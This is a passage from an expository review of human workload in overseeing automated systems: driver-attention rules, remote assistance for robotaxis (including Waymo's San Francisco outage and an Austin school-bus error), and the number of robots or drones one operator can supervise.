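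A driver who stares straight ahead while going over an argument with her boss passes both the hand and eye checks. The regulation defines disengagement as a current inability to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene, as determined by the system, but its introduction states that the monitoring can't directly assess cognitive disengagement. The system has to infer the driver's mental state from where her hands are and where she is looking, and this inference is weakest for the kind of inattention that monotony encourages.

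A camera could do better if it also checked whether the driver looks at what matters, such as a car cutting in. The monitoring system would have to compare her gaze with what the car's outside sensors detect. Even then, she could look at the other car without noticing it.

Cameras also work less well in poor lighting or when something covers the face. Liang and colleagues are inconsistent about how well researchers have tested cameras for predicting takeover time. In their text, they describe visual attention as consistently validated and ready for use, but in their table they list it as "emerging". They put wearable heart sensors, which are disturbed by movement, in the same category.

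A Level 3 system needs to detect whether the driver is awake, in her seat and able to respond. Checking whether she is looking at the road is the wrong test, because she is allowed to look elsewhere. A driver absorbed in a novel might be fine with 10 seconds to take over, whereas one dozing with her face towards the windscreen would not be.

### The rules in 2026

UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, entered into force on 22 September 2024. UN delegates adopted the 02 series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The amendments let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere, and the system checks that they are looking ahead.

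The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects to this reliance on gaze. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that eye tracking cannot show whether a driver's mind is elsewhere, and that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable. The objection is hard to dismiss because the regulation's own introduction acknowledges the first point.

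Some governments had doubts too. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that at a drafting session in January, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each new series adds uses and isn't meant to correct safety faults. That explains why the rules keep changing, but it isn't evidence that they are safe. Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but feared that the changes would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving.

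The June amendments are probably not in force yet. Such changes take effect unless enough countries object within six months of the official notification (European Commission, 2025). Amendments from the March 2026 session were provisionally due to take effect in early October, so a similar timetable would put the June changes in force around January 2027.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane and prompts the driver to take over when necessary. UN working groups have been amending it to fit a new regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026. According to UN News (2026), the new regulation requires these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor their performance after deployment. The regulation doesn't cover assisted driving. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated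 Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA wants the driver's role to be clear and consistent across different sets of rules, and warns against underestimating the demands on people who have to supervise such systems.

The EU has a separate rule on distraction warnings, Delegated Regulation 2023/2590. It is the basis for the new UN Regulation 183, which delegates adopted in March 2026 and which is expected to enter into force on 20 October. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) describes these systems as detecting when a driver has looked away from the driving task for too long and then warning her. They should detect a driver who is reading a phone in her lap, but not one who is looking at the road while thinking about an argument with her boss.

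## Remote operators and driverless fleets

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so when it gets stuck, help comes from a remote operator who may never have seen the street it is on. The operator's workload depends partly on the number of vehicles assigned, but more on whether the job is to monitor them, respond to requests for help or drive them remotely.

### Watching, answering and driving

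*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often use different names for the same remote task, or one name for different tasks. Most of the schemes it compares include three jobs.

In remote monitoring, a person observes data from vehicles and judges whether they are all right, without influencing how they move. She has to keep watching when nothing is wrong and divide her attention between several vehicles, so the job can produce both underload and overload in the same hour.

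In remote assistance, the vehicle determines when to request help from a person. The SAE definition that Shi and colleagues quote calls this help "event-driven". An assistant can ignore a vehicle until it sends a request, but then she has to understand a scene she hasn't been following. Her workload depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes.

A remote driver controls one vehicle in real time, which takes nearly all her attention. Shi and colleagues distinguish driving a whole trip remotely from taking over briefly when an automated vehicle sends a request.

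Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as preceding or accompanying the other two jobs, not as a separate form of remote operation. That makes sense for an engineer designing the data link. But the distinction matters a great deal for workload, because glancing at one vehicle's cameras before responding to its request is a very different task from watching many vehicles all day.

### Why five vehicles in Coventry

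Estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, according to Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). They attribute the spread partly to experiments that mixed watching vehicles with helping them. Fan-out, the usual measure for robots, also depends on both tasks. Bogg and Birrell therefore tested watching alone.

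Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) describes its 24 participants as experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring. Each person watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles, for 15 minutes per fleet. If a vehicle seemed stuck, the participant assigned it to an imaginary second operator and went back to watching.

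A companion paper, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), describes the display. Each vehicle appeared as a video from a forward-facing camera, with a coloured border, a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a short message such as "Stopped In Congestion". About once every ten minutes, each vehicle got into a situation designed to tempt the participant to intervene, such as staying put after a traffic light turned green. Participants therefore faced such a situation about every two minutes with five vehicles and about every 67 seconds with nine. They also had many ordinary stops to ignore.

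Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring performance was best with five to seven. With three, people tended to micromanage, handing over vehicles that needed no help. Five was the only tested fleet size that did well on both measures, but this is limited support for choosing five, because seven was about as good for monitoring and the researchers didn't test four or six.

The journal abstract reports that people could handle temporary surges to nine vehicles without a significant drop in performance, but the university's press release describes a considerable drop. Both could be true if performance fell but varied too much between people for the fall to reach significance. The researchers chose a sample of 24 to have an 80% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

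Part of any decline may also come from smaller pictures. All the videos shared one 50-inch display, divided equally, so each video in a fleet of nine had a third of the area it had in a fleet of three. Results might differ in a control room with more screens.

Most of the load must come from looking and remembering, which the workload ratio doesn't include, because participants spent too little time responding to explain a limit of five vehicles. They took 13 seconds on average to respond. Even if they were working hard for all of that time, nine vehicles would have taken up only about 12 seconds of each minute, a workload ratio of 0.2.

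Participants also relied heavily on what the vehicles reported. They helped 92% of the time when a vehicle sent a help request, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it didn't. A human monitor is most valuable when a vehicle has a problem it hasn't detected, but a person who mostly follows the vehicle's messages may add little in those cases.

Bogg and Birrell also removed a visual alert from some long stops. Normally the border turned amber after ten seconds to show that the vehicle had stopped but was expected to move again. They predicted that people would miss more problems without the alert. Instead, people intervened more, both when help was needed and when it wasn't. The researchers attribute this to discomfort with unfinished events and a preference for action over waiting. A simpler explanation is that participants had learned to expect the amber border and took its absence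 as a sign that something had broken. In either case, a reassuring alert can also discourage people from intervening when help is needed.

Fifteen-minute sessions with a possible problem every minute or two can't show how well someone monitors five vehicles through a night shift in which almost nothing happens. The figure of five applies to novices using this display at this rate of events.

### Seventy people for 3,000 vehicles

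Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, more than eight times the Coventry figure. Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026) reports that the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 by August, so the February ratio may be out of date.

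The two numbers are compatible because Waymo's agents respond to specific requests from vehicles rather than watching them. The driving software can use or reject their advice. Monitoring all 3,000 vehicles in groups of five would require 600 people on duty. An agent who only answers requests could easily serve 43 vehicles if each sent one request an hour, but couldn't keep up if each sent one a minute.

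Under this arrangement, nobody is watching for problems that the vehicle fails to recognise. A Level 4 vehicle is supposed to recognise them, or at least to stop safely. Whether it does depends on the software, so a low workload among the control-room agents is not evidence either way.

Some companies have proposed that one person supervise more than 30 vehicles, according to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review from Coventry University. The review argues that remote work is fundamentally different from sitting in the vehicle as a safety driver, and that companies are too optimistic about replacing safety drivers with remote operators. If "supervise" means watching, 30 vehicles is far more than the Coventry experiment supports.

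### Starting cold, with a camera and a delay

The same review lists fragmented attention, communication delays and changed task demands among the difficulties of remote work, and links them to poorer situation awareness, higher workload and less ability to intervene in time.

A remote driver who takes over only occasionally has a harder version of the Level 3 driver's problem. The Level 3 driver has felt the car brake and can turn her head to look around, while the remote driver may have been idle or helping a vehicle in another city, and has to build her picture of the traffic entirely from screens. If the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe, she can take a minute to do this. If it is still moving, the time budgets from the takeover experiments are probably too short for her, because the participants were already in the driver's seat.

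Handling two requests together also takes the operator more than twice the effort of handling one. Suppose each needs 12 seconds. If she finishes one before starting the other, the vehicles get their answers after 12 and 24 seconds, an average of 18. If she switches back and forth, both wait nearly 24 seconds, plus any time she loses finding her place again. A system that shows her one request at a time avoids this, provided it puts urgent requests first. In the remote-assistance experiment with 37 people described earlier, the extra mental load of a memory task made performance worse.

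In the Coventry experiment, more than half of the unnecessary interventions (53.7%) came while a vehicle was picking up or dropping off passengers. The forward camera couldn't show whether anyone was getting in or out, and participants asked for interior video or progress messages. One said that the longer a stop went on without news, the more it looked like a malfunction. Across all events, the likelihood of an intervention correlated strongly with the length of the stop (0.83). More cameras would settle some of these doubts but would also give the operator more to look at.

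Delay, or latency, matters in proportion to speed. The video a remote driver sees is delayed, and her steering commands take time to reach the vehicle. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, half a second passes between an event and the vehicle's earliest possible response, not counting her reaction time. In that half second the vehicle covers 6.7 metres at 30 mph and 2.2 metres at 10 mph. The driver also has to predict how each turn of the wheel will affect the vehicle, because she can't see the effect immediately. If she turns further while she waits, she will overcorrect.

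US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the communication delay between their vehicles and remote operators. Five gave figures, which his office published in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), but Tesla and Aurora did not. Waymo reported one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, Nuro reported 200, and May Mobility reported 100 to 140. Motional's video took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator, and the operator's reply took 80 to get back.

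The worst delays can be much longer than the average. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, about four times its average, and Zoox's was 333 milliseconds. A remote driver can get used to a steady delay by steering earlier, but a sudden increase can come in the middle of a manoeuvre, before she has time to adjust.

Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. When an agent takes 12 seconds to answer a stationary vehicle, a half-second transmission delay lengthens the wait by about 4%. The delay could still matter if the answer depends on something that moves, such as a gap in traffic, and the vehicle then needs to check with its own sensors before acting on the advice. Waiting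 for a free agent can take far longer than these transmission delays.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and they wait for the reply. The reply normally comes promptly.

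Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission make it possible to reconstruct what happened. Waymo (2026) answered the regulator's questions on 30 January. The city's transport agency replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened | Account |
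|---|---|---|
| About 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its vehicles have no notable trouble for several hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts to recall some vehicles because its own depots have lost power; 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline | Both |
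| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual volume, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless vehicles | SFMTA |

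Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the vehicle driving on by itself.

Some accounts confuse stoppages with vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and a hearing summary from the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), describes more than 1,500 as stalling. Only 829 vehicles were in the area, and the larger figure counts stoppages. Each vehicle had about two on average, although some may have had none and others several.

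Waymo points out that not every stoppage happened at a dark signal, since congestion and erratic drivers also held vehicles up. The 96% figure does not account for how long vehicles were stopped. A vehicle that blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives away counts as resolved without retrieval, just like one that waits for two minutes. Waymo did not disclose how long the stoppages lasted or where they happened, and the city's request for that data was still before the regulator when it filed its comments.

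The remaining 4% comes to at most 64 vehicles. KQED reports that Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own crews or tow trucks and two by police or firefighters. The city recorded at least four cases in which emergency workers moved a vehicle, and it expects that its staff failed to record others because they were busy.

The 53-minute call that the hearing publicized was to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, not to the agents who answer vehicles, and most of it was spent on hold. From about 3 to 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, which took two hours and 36 minutes altogether. Waymo's overload thus added to the workload of dispatchers who were already handling more emergency calls from the public than usual that day, 3,978 instead of 2,785.

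Waymo's main explanation is a backlog of vehicle requests, which fits the period after 5 p.m. but doesn't obviously fit the vehicle that was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., nearly three hours before the surge. The many reports after 6 p.m. are easier to explain. Suspending the service stops new rides, but vehicles already out still have to get through the dark junctions to park or return to a depot, and people may not report a blocked street until it has been blocked for a while.

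Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not a software fault. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having problems. The distinction is useful, but the vehicles' software did generate the questions. Each vehicle's caution was sensible on its own, but hundreds of vehicles sending questions at the same time created a queue.

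### How the queue works

A rough calculation shows how little it takes. Only two of its inputs are published figures, the 70 agents and the 829 vehicles, and the 70 is from February, so the number on duty in December may have been different. The rest are assumptions:

- Every agent can answer every request, one at a time, without a break.
- Each answer takes 30 seconds.
- The whole fleet normally sends 100 requests a minute.
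- During the outage, each of the 829 vehicles sends one extra request every five minutes, which adds 166 a minute.

Seventy agents who each answer two requests a minute can handle 140 a minute, which comfortably covers the normal 100 but not the surge of 266. If each answer takes only 10 seconds, they can handle 420 a minute, which is enough for the surge.

| | Normal, 30 s | Outage, 30 s | Outage, 10 s |
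|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 100 | 266 | 266 |
| Capacity per minute | 140 | 140 | 420 |
| Time required ÷ time available | 0.71 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| Growth of the backlog per minute | 0 | 126 | 0 |

In the middle column, about 280 vehicles are waiting after a little over two minutes. The next vehicle to request help will wait two minutes for an answer, long enough to count as a stoppage. The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send a second request. But if the agents answer requests in order of arrival, vehicles in other cities also have to wait, even though the traffic lights there are working.

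Chance alone would almost never cause this. If vehicles sent an average of 100 requests a minute, independently of one another, the number in a given minute would usually be between 80 and 120 and would very rarely exceed 140. A company could run for months with 70 agents and conclude that it had plenty. But the requests are no longer independent when one event, such as a power cut, makes hundreds of vehicles request help for the same reason. A ratio of vehicles to agents that works on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence that there will be enough agents in an emergency.

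Waymo's remote agents answered more slowly on 20 December, so demand must have exceeded capacity that evening. The numbers in the right-hand column don't describe that situation. Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo was slightly short of agents or needed twice as many, because it hasn't published how often its vehicles request help or how long agents take to answer. If vehicles made 266 requests a minute and each answer took 30 seconds, Waymo would have needed 133 agents. Seventy agents could have kept up only by answering each request in an average of 15.8 seconds, and agents under pressure might reach that speed by looking less carefully.

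### Waymo's fixes, and the Fourth of July

Waymo has concentrated on having its vehicles send fewer requests, though it could also add agents or speed up their answers. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the outage, explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It also reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday.

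By the end of January, Waymo could mark a region as having a blackout so that vehicles there would send fewer requests. It had also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in questions about dead traffic signals. Its product director told a city hearing in March that in a regional outage, vehicles at dead traffic signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

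This is a better remedy than telling agents to hurry, because it reduces the number of requests they receive. In the worked example, though, it would have to eliminate about three-quarters of the extra requests before 70 agents could keep up at 30 seconds per request. It also removes a human check from junctions where Waymo once thought one was worthwhile. Waymo cites the large number of junctions its vehicles crossed successfully as evidence that the check is unnecessary, but it hasn't published how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake there.

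Waymo also told the hearing that it could add agents when demand rises and that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it couldn't say how many staff it had added. SFCTA lists more training for hotline staff and a way of prioritising problems among the other changes. The dispatcher's call in December had lasted more than 50 minutes. From 1 July 2026, a state law required companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

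Three days after that deadline, more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks in the north of San Francisco, and dozens of Waymo's robotaxis got stuck in the traffic. In KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026), Waymo blames extreme congestion and acknowledges that some vehicles ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. The available accounts don't attribute the problem to assistants falling behind again, and faster answers would not have helped the vehicles with flat batteries.

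Mayor Daniel Lurie linked the two events in a letter to the state government. The passages quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) describe vehicles that stopped among crowds and traffic and blocked key streets. The letter also cites reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff didn't work as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). None of these complaints mentions a backlog of requests.

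Public transport couldn't cope with the crowd and many people drove, so the robotaxis were not the only cause of the traffic. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a line of stalled Waymos blocked a road connecting to an important roundabout, but the most pointed criticism it describes came from Uber, a competitor. On the public evidence, the bottleneck on the Fourth of July was road space and recovery crews. Waymo declined to give numbers, however, so a shortage of agents could have made things worse without anyone outside the company knowing.

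More broadly, both failures occurred because many vehicles met the same problem in the same place at the same time. Fixing the response to dark traffic lights doesn't help with fireworks, and fixing both responses wouldn't help if the mobile network failed. Law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, calls for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants, and overwhelmed retrieval crews.

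### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistants answer late when the queue of requests is long. They can also give a wrong answer on time, as one did in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus in Texas stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as state law requires. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

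The vehicle was right to stop, but the person assisting it remotely made it break the law. The NTSB doesn't say that she was overloaded, nor does it report how many requests she had handled that morning, how long she took or what her screen showed. She might have been rushing, bored or working with a poor view, or she might have seen four cars drive past and concluded that the signals were off. Each of these explanations would call for a different remedy.

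Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown her an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. She was working in Michigan, and the Waymo agents without US licences work abroad. The bus was stationary with its stop arms extended throughout, so a picture half a second old should have shown the same thing.

Whatever the cause, Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "no", because a wrong "no" may send the vehicle past children, while a wrong "yes" only makes it wait a little longer behind a harmless bus. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, since two people who look at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake, and the second check would add to the queue.

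The US road-safety regulator had opened an evaluation of similar school-bus incidents in October 2025, before this agent's error in January, and Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. The NTSB was still investigating the cause of the January error and the other Austin incidents when it published its account on 3 March.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

Zoox wrote to Markey's office that its vehicles wouldn't act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk, and Waymo wrote that its software can reject an agent's suggestions. The Austin vehicle didn't reject the "No". The safeguard may work in other cases, but it is limited because a vehicle requests help when its software is uncertain, which is also when the software has the least basis for overruling the answer.

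Markey had written to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions. His office's other main findings concern who the remote workers are and how often they step in:

- None of the seven companies would disclose how frequently its remote staff help its vehicles.
- Only Waymo uses agents overseas. They make up about half of its agents and work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.
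- Waymo requires those agents to have a local driving licence, not a US one. At Motional, a few staff have no licence because of a disability.
- Tesla's remote staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. The other companies' staff generally only advise.

Markey presents the agents' location and licensing as safety risks. An agent who learned to drive under different rules might misjudge an American junction, but Markey's report does not compare error rates between agents in the two countries. Waymo's product director told the San Francisco hearing that the agents' location had played no part in the outage. The queue calculation partly supports this claim, because an extra tenth of a second of delay is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes.

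The most serious finding for judging workload is the refusal to disclose how often vehicles request help. These rates are essential for judging whether there are enough people to respond. Markey wants them because he thinks they would reveal how autonomous the vehicles are, but they are a poor measure of autonomy, since some vehicles may request help often without needing it and others may never request it even when they do.

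He has asked the road-safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation. If the companies have to publish data, an average number of requests per mile would be of little use, because the San Francisco agents were presumably coping well on average. The regulator would need the number of requests in the busiest minutes, the number of agents on duty at the time, the longest response times, and the number of wrong answers.

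## Robot operators and people working beside robots

A robot in a damaged reactor building moves slowly, so half a second of delay is less dangerous than it would be for a vehicle on a road. But the robot's operator often has to do delicate work, such as turning a valve, with a limited view and possibly no sense of touch.

### What makes direct control hard

The operator sees only the camera's narrow, flat picture, so she has to remember what the robot has already passed, and she can't lean over to check whether a wheel will clear a pipe. Drone pilots also have to allow for the direction the drone is facing. When it faces the pilot, pushing the stick left sends it to her right. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of mental rotation.

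Better camera views reduce mental workload. In *Cognitive Workload in Human-Robot Collaboration in Construction*, a review of 32 studies, Antwi, Xu and colleagues report lower workload with several camera views than with one. Flying cameras also did better than cameras on the ground, especially when they adjusted their viewpoint to the task. Almost half of the studies relied only on people's own ratings of their workload.

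The same review reports that workload rises with delay. If a gripper is moving at 10 centimetres a second, a half-second delay makes the operator overshoot by 5 centimetres. The operator can avoid this by moving in short steps and waiting for the picture to update after each one, but over 40 steps the waiting adds 20 seconds.

Some robots are awkward to control because the operator has to switch a single controller between the base, waist, camera and arm. She can move only one part at a time and has to remember which one is active. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) reports that operators completed tasks markedly faster when more parts had their own controls. Novices still tended to move one part at a time, so separate controls probably help experienced operators most.

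The choice of robot may also affect mental workload. In *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024), non-experts reported high effort with all three robots tested. Their mental workload was about the same whether they used a virtual-reality controller or a sensor glove, but it was lower with the one robot that had both a long reach and a steady arm. That robot was in Japan and the other two were in Britain, so differences between the participants could also explain the result.

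Antwi and colleagues report that operators had a lower workload with both visual and touch feedback than with only one of them. They also report that weakened force feedback caused less workload than realistic feedback. An operator may need to know that the gripper has touched something without having to push against the full force.

### A touchscreen for swabbing

Checking a surface for radioactive contamination combines several of these difficulties, because the operator has to follow a path while pressing neither too hard nor too lightly. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Bristol do a simulated version of this task with a robot arm in Genoa, with a round-trip delay of under 100 milliseconds.

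Each person used a joystick controller, a touchscreen and a one-click mode in which the robot replayed a stored path. With the touchscreen, the person moved a finger across the live video and the arm followed, while the robot itself controlled how hard it pressed on the surface.

The median completion time fell from 5.4 minutes with the joystick to 2.5 minutes with the touchscreen. On a wavy path, people covered 90.7% of the target area with the touchscreen and 84.1% with the joystick, and they strayed outside it less with the touchscreen. Average NASA-TLX scores were 52 for the joystick, 43 for the touchscreen and 31 for the one-click mode.

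Unfamiliarity with the joystick probably doesn't explain the difference, since 18 of the 20 participants considered themselves proficient with controllers or simulators. But a flat surface suits a flat screen, so the advantage could shrink for a job such as turning a valve, where the gripper must move and rotate in three dimensions.

The one-click score isn't a realistic target, because a stored path works only if nothing in the scene has changed. The score is still about twice the average for the two samples of people who only waited, which suggests that watching a robot takes some effort even when the robot needs no help.

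### Two operators, two robots

Some missions need two different robots, each with its own operator. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues tested eight pairs of operators in a simulated nuclear power plant (*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, 2026). One person flew a drone with a radiation sensor, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They had to find and shut off a radiation source, then bring a dummy to safety.

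Each pair worked in three arrangements. With the shared display, both operators saw the views from both robots' cameras and three fixed cameras. With separate displays, each operator saw only their own robot's view.

| | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
| Collisions per trial | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
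| Correct answers about the situation | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |
| NASA-TLX score | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |

When operators sat together, separate displays more than tripled robot collisions but did not significantly change workload ratings. A team comparing the two displays using only NASA-TLX might have concluded that they were about equally good. When the operators were separated, the number of collisions was similar, but the ratings rose by almost 20 points. In this experiment, the ratings tracked whether operators sat together more closely than they tracked collisions.

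The pairs with separate displays probably lost time because they had to describe what they saw. The experiment didn't test operators who were apart and used separate displays, so it can't show whether the two disadvantages add up. Most participants were students, and they could grasp the dummy with a single click, so real operators would have a harder job.

Greater skill with games and spatial tasks was associated with fewer collisions (a correlation of −0.81) but had little relation to workload ratings (−0.16). People in this study blinked more as their workload rose, whereas participants in the touchscreen study blinked more as it fell. Talking doesn't explain this difference, because the pairs with separate displays talked the most and their blinking did not change significantly.

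### How many robots can one person handle?

Once a robot can navigate by itself, the operator can leave it and help another. The number of robots one operator can handle, called fan-out, depends on how long a robot works well without attention (neglect time) and how long the operator needs to get it going again (interaction time). *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) calls these neglect tolerance and interaction effort.

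Suppose a robot can run for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it runs, the operator has time to help 60/15 = 4 others. Counting the first robot, she can handle five:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time = 1 + 60/15 = 5

Five robots need 75 seconds of the operator's attention in every 75-second cycle, so her workload ratio is exactly 1. The formula gives the number of robots that leaves her no spare time, so a sensible employer would assign fewer.

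Robots may also have to wait for the operator. If each one waits 5 seconds before she starts to help, the usual correction adds the wait to the interaction time, and fan-out falls to 1 + 60/20 = 4. This is right if she spends those 5 seconds noticing the robot and finding it on her screen. If the robot waits only because she is busy with another one, the corrected fan-out is too low. Five robots on an 80-second cycle would need only 75 seconds of her time, although each would stand idle for 5 seconds.

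### What the formula leaves out

Switching between robots takes time. If the operator needs 3 seconds to recall what a robot was doing, fan-out falls from 5 to 1 + 60/18, or about 4.3. Researchers can't measure this delay in a trial with a single robot. Xu and colleagues found a related problem while designing an interface for supervising drones. Early versions zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it. Pilots could take control faster but lost track of the wider mission, so the designers replaced this with a gentler zoom.

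The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time. If all five stop together, the last one waits a minute before the operator reaches it. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the operator's load from measurements of one robot doing four tasks. In the test-tube task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds. Ten such robots would take up about 31% of one person's time, and the fan-out formula would put the limit at more than 30 robots.

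The paper warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be. If the ten robots needed help independently, two or more would need it at once about 3.6% of the time, or 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That may be tolerable for robots on a bench, but the estimate would not hold if a shared fault made several need help together, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

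Uneven difficulty causes trouble even when the average stays the same. Suppose nine out of ten interventions take 10 seconds and the tenth takes 60. The average is still 15 seconds, so fan-out is still 5. But during the 60-second intervention, the other four robots all reach the end of their neglect time.

Finally, the formula assumes that an operator's attention helps the robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people intervened while a robot was exploring tunnels, and the researchers simulated what happened next. The robot covered more ground than it did alone when experts or people with intermediate skill intervened. Novices made no significant difference on average, and some made things worse. A novice supervising five robots may therefore be fully occupied without improving the robots' performance.

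### Limits in practice

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, is lowest when the operator drives the robot directly. In *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026), an operator drove one robot between fixed security cameras slightly faster than an automatic system did, but the researchers judged that driving several robots across separate camera views would be too demanding for one person. This fits the formula, because a robot that needs constant steering can't be left alone, so its neglect time is zero and the fan-out is 1.

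One operator can usefully control more robots when the robots are more autonomous. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a search task by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. They suspected that this number depends heavily on the task.

Xu and colleagues had six professional pilots supervise 5 to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of the site. They could manage 5 to 10 drones while keeping track of the situation. With more than 10, they increasingly waited for alerts instead of following the whole fleet.

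When a pilot took control of one drone, the others carried on, resolved conflicts between their routes, returned home or held their position. This makes it much less dangerous to leave them unattended, so the range may not apply to drones that need more help. Six pilots are also too few to locate the limit precisely. The range overlaps with the five to seven road vehicles that people monitored best in the Coventry experiment, but those people could only watch and hand vehicles over.

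### One commander and a hundred robots

One person has commanded more than 100 robots, although even ten drones were too many for some purposes. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises held at US Army urban training sites as part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system from that programme designed to let one operator deploy and monitor up to 250 air and ground vehicles.

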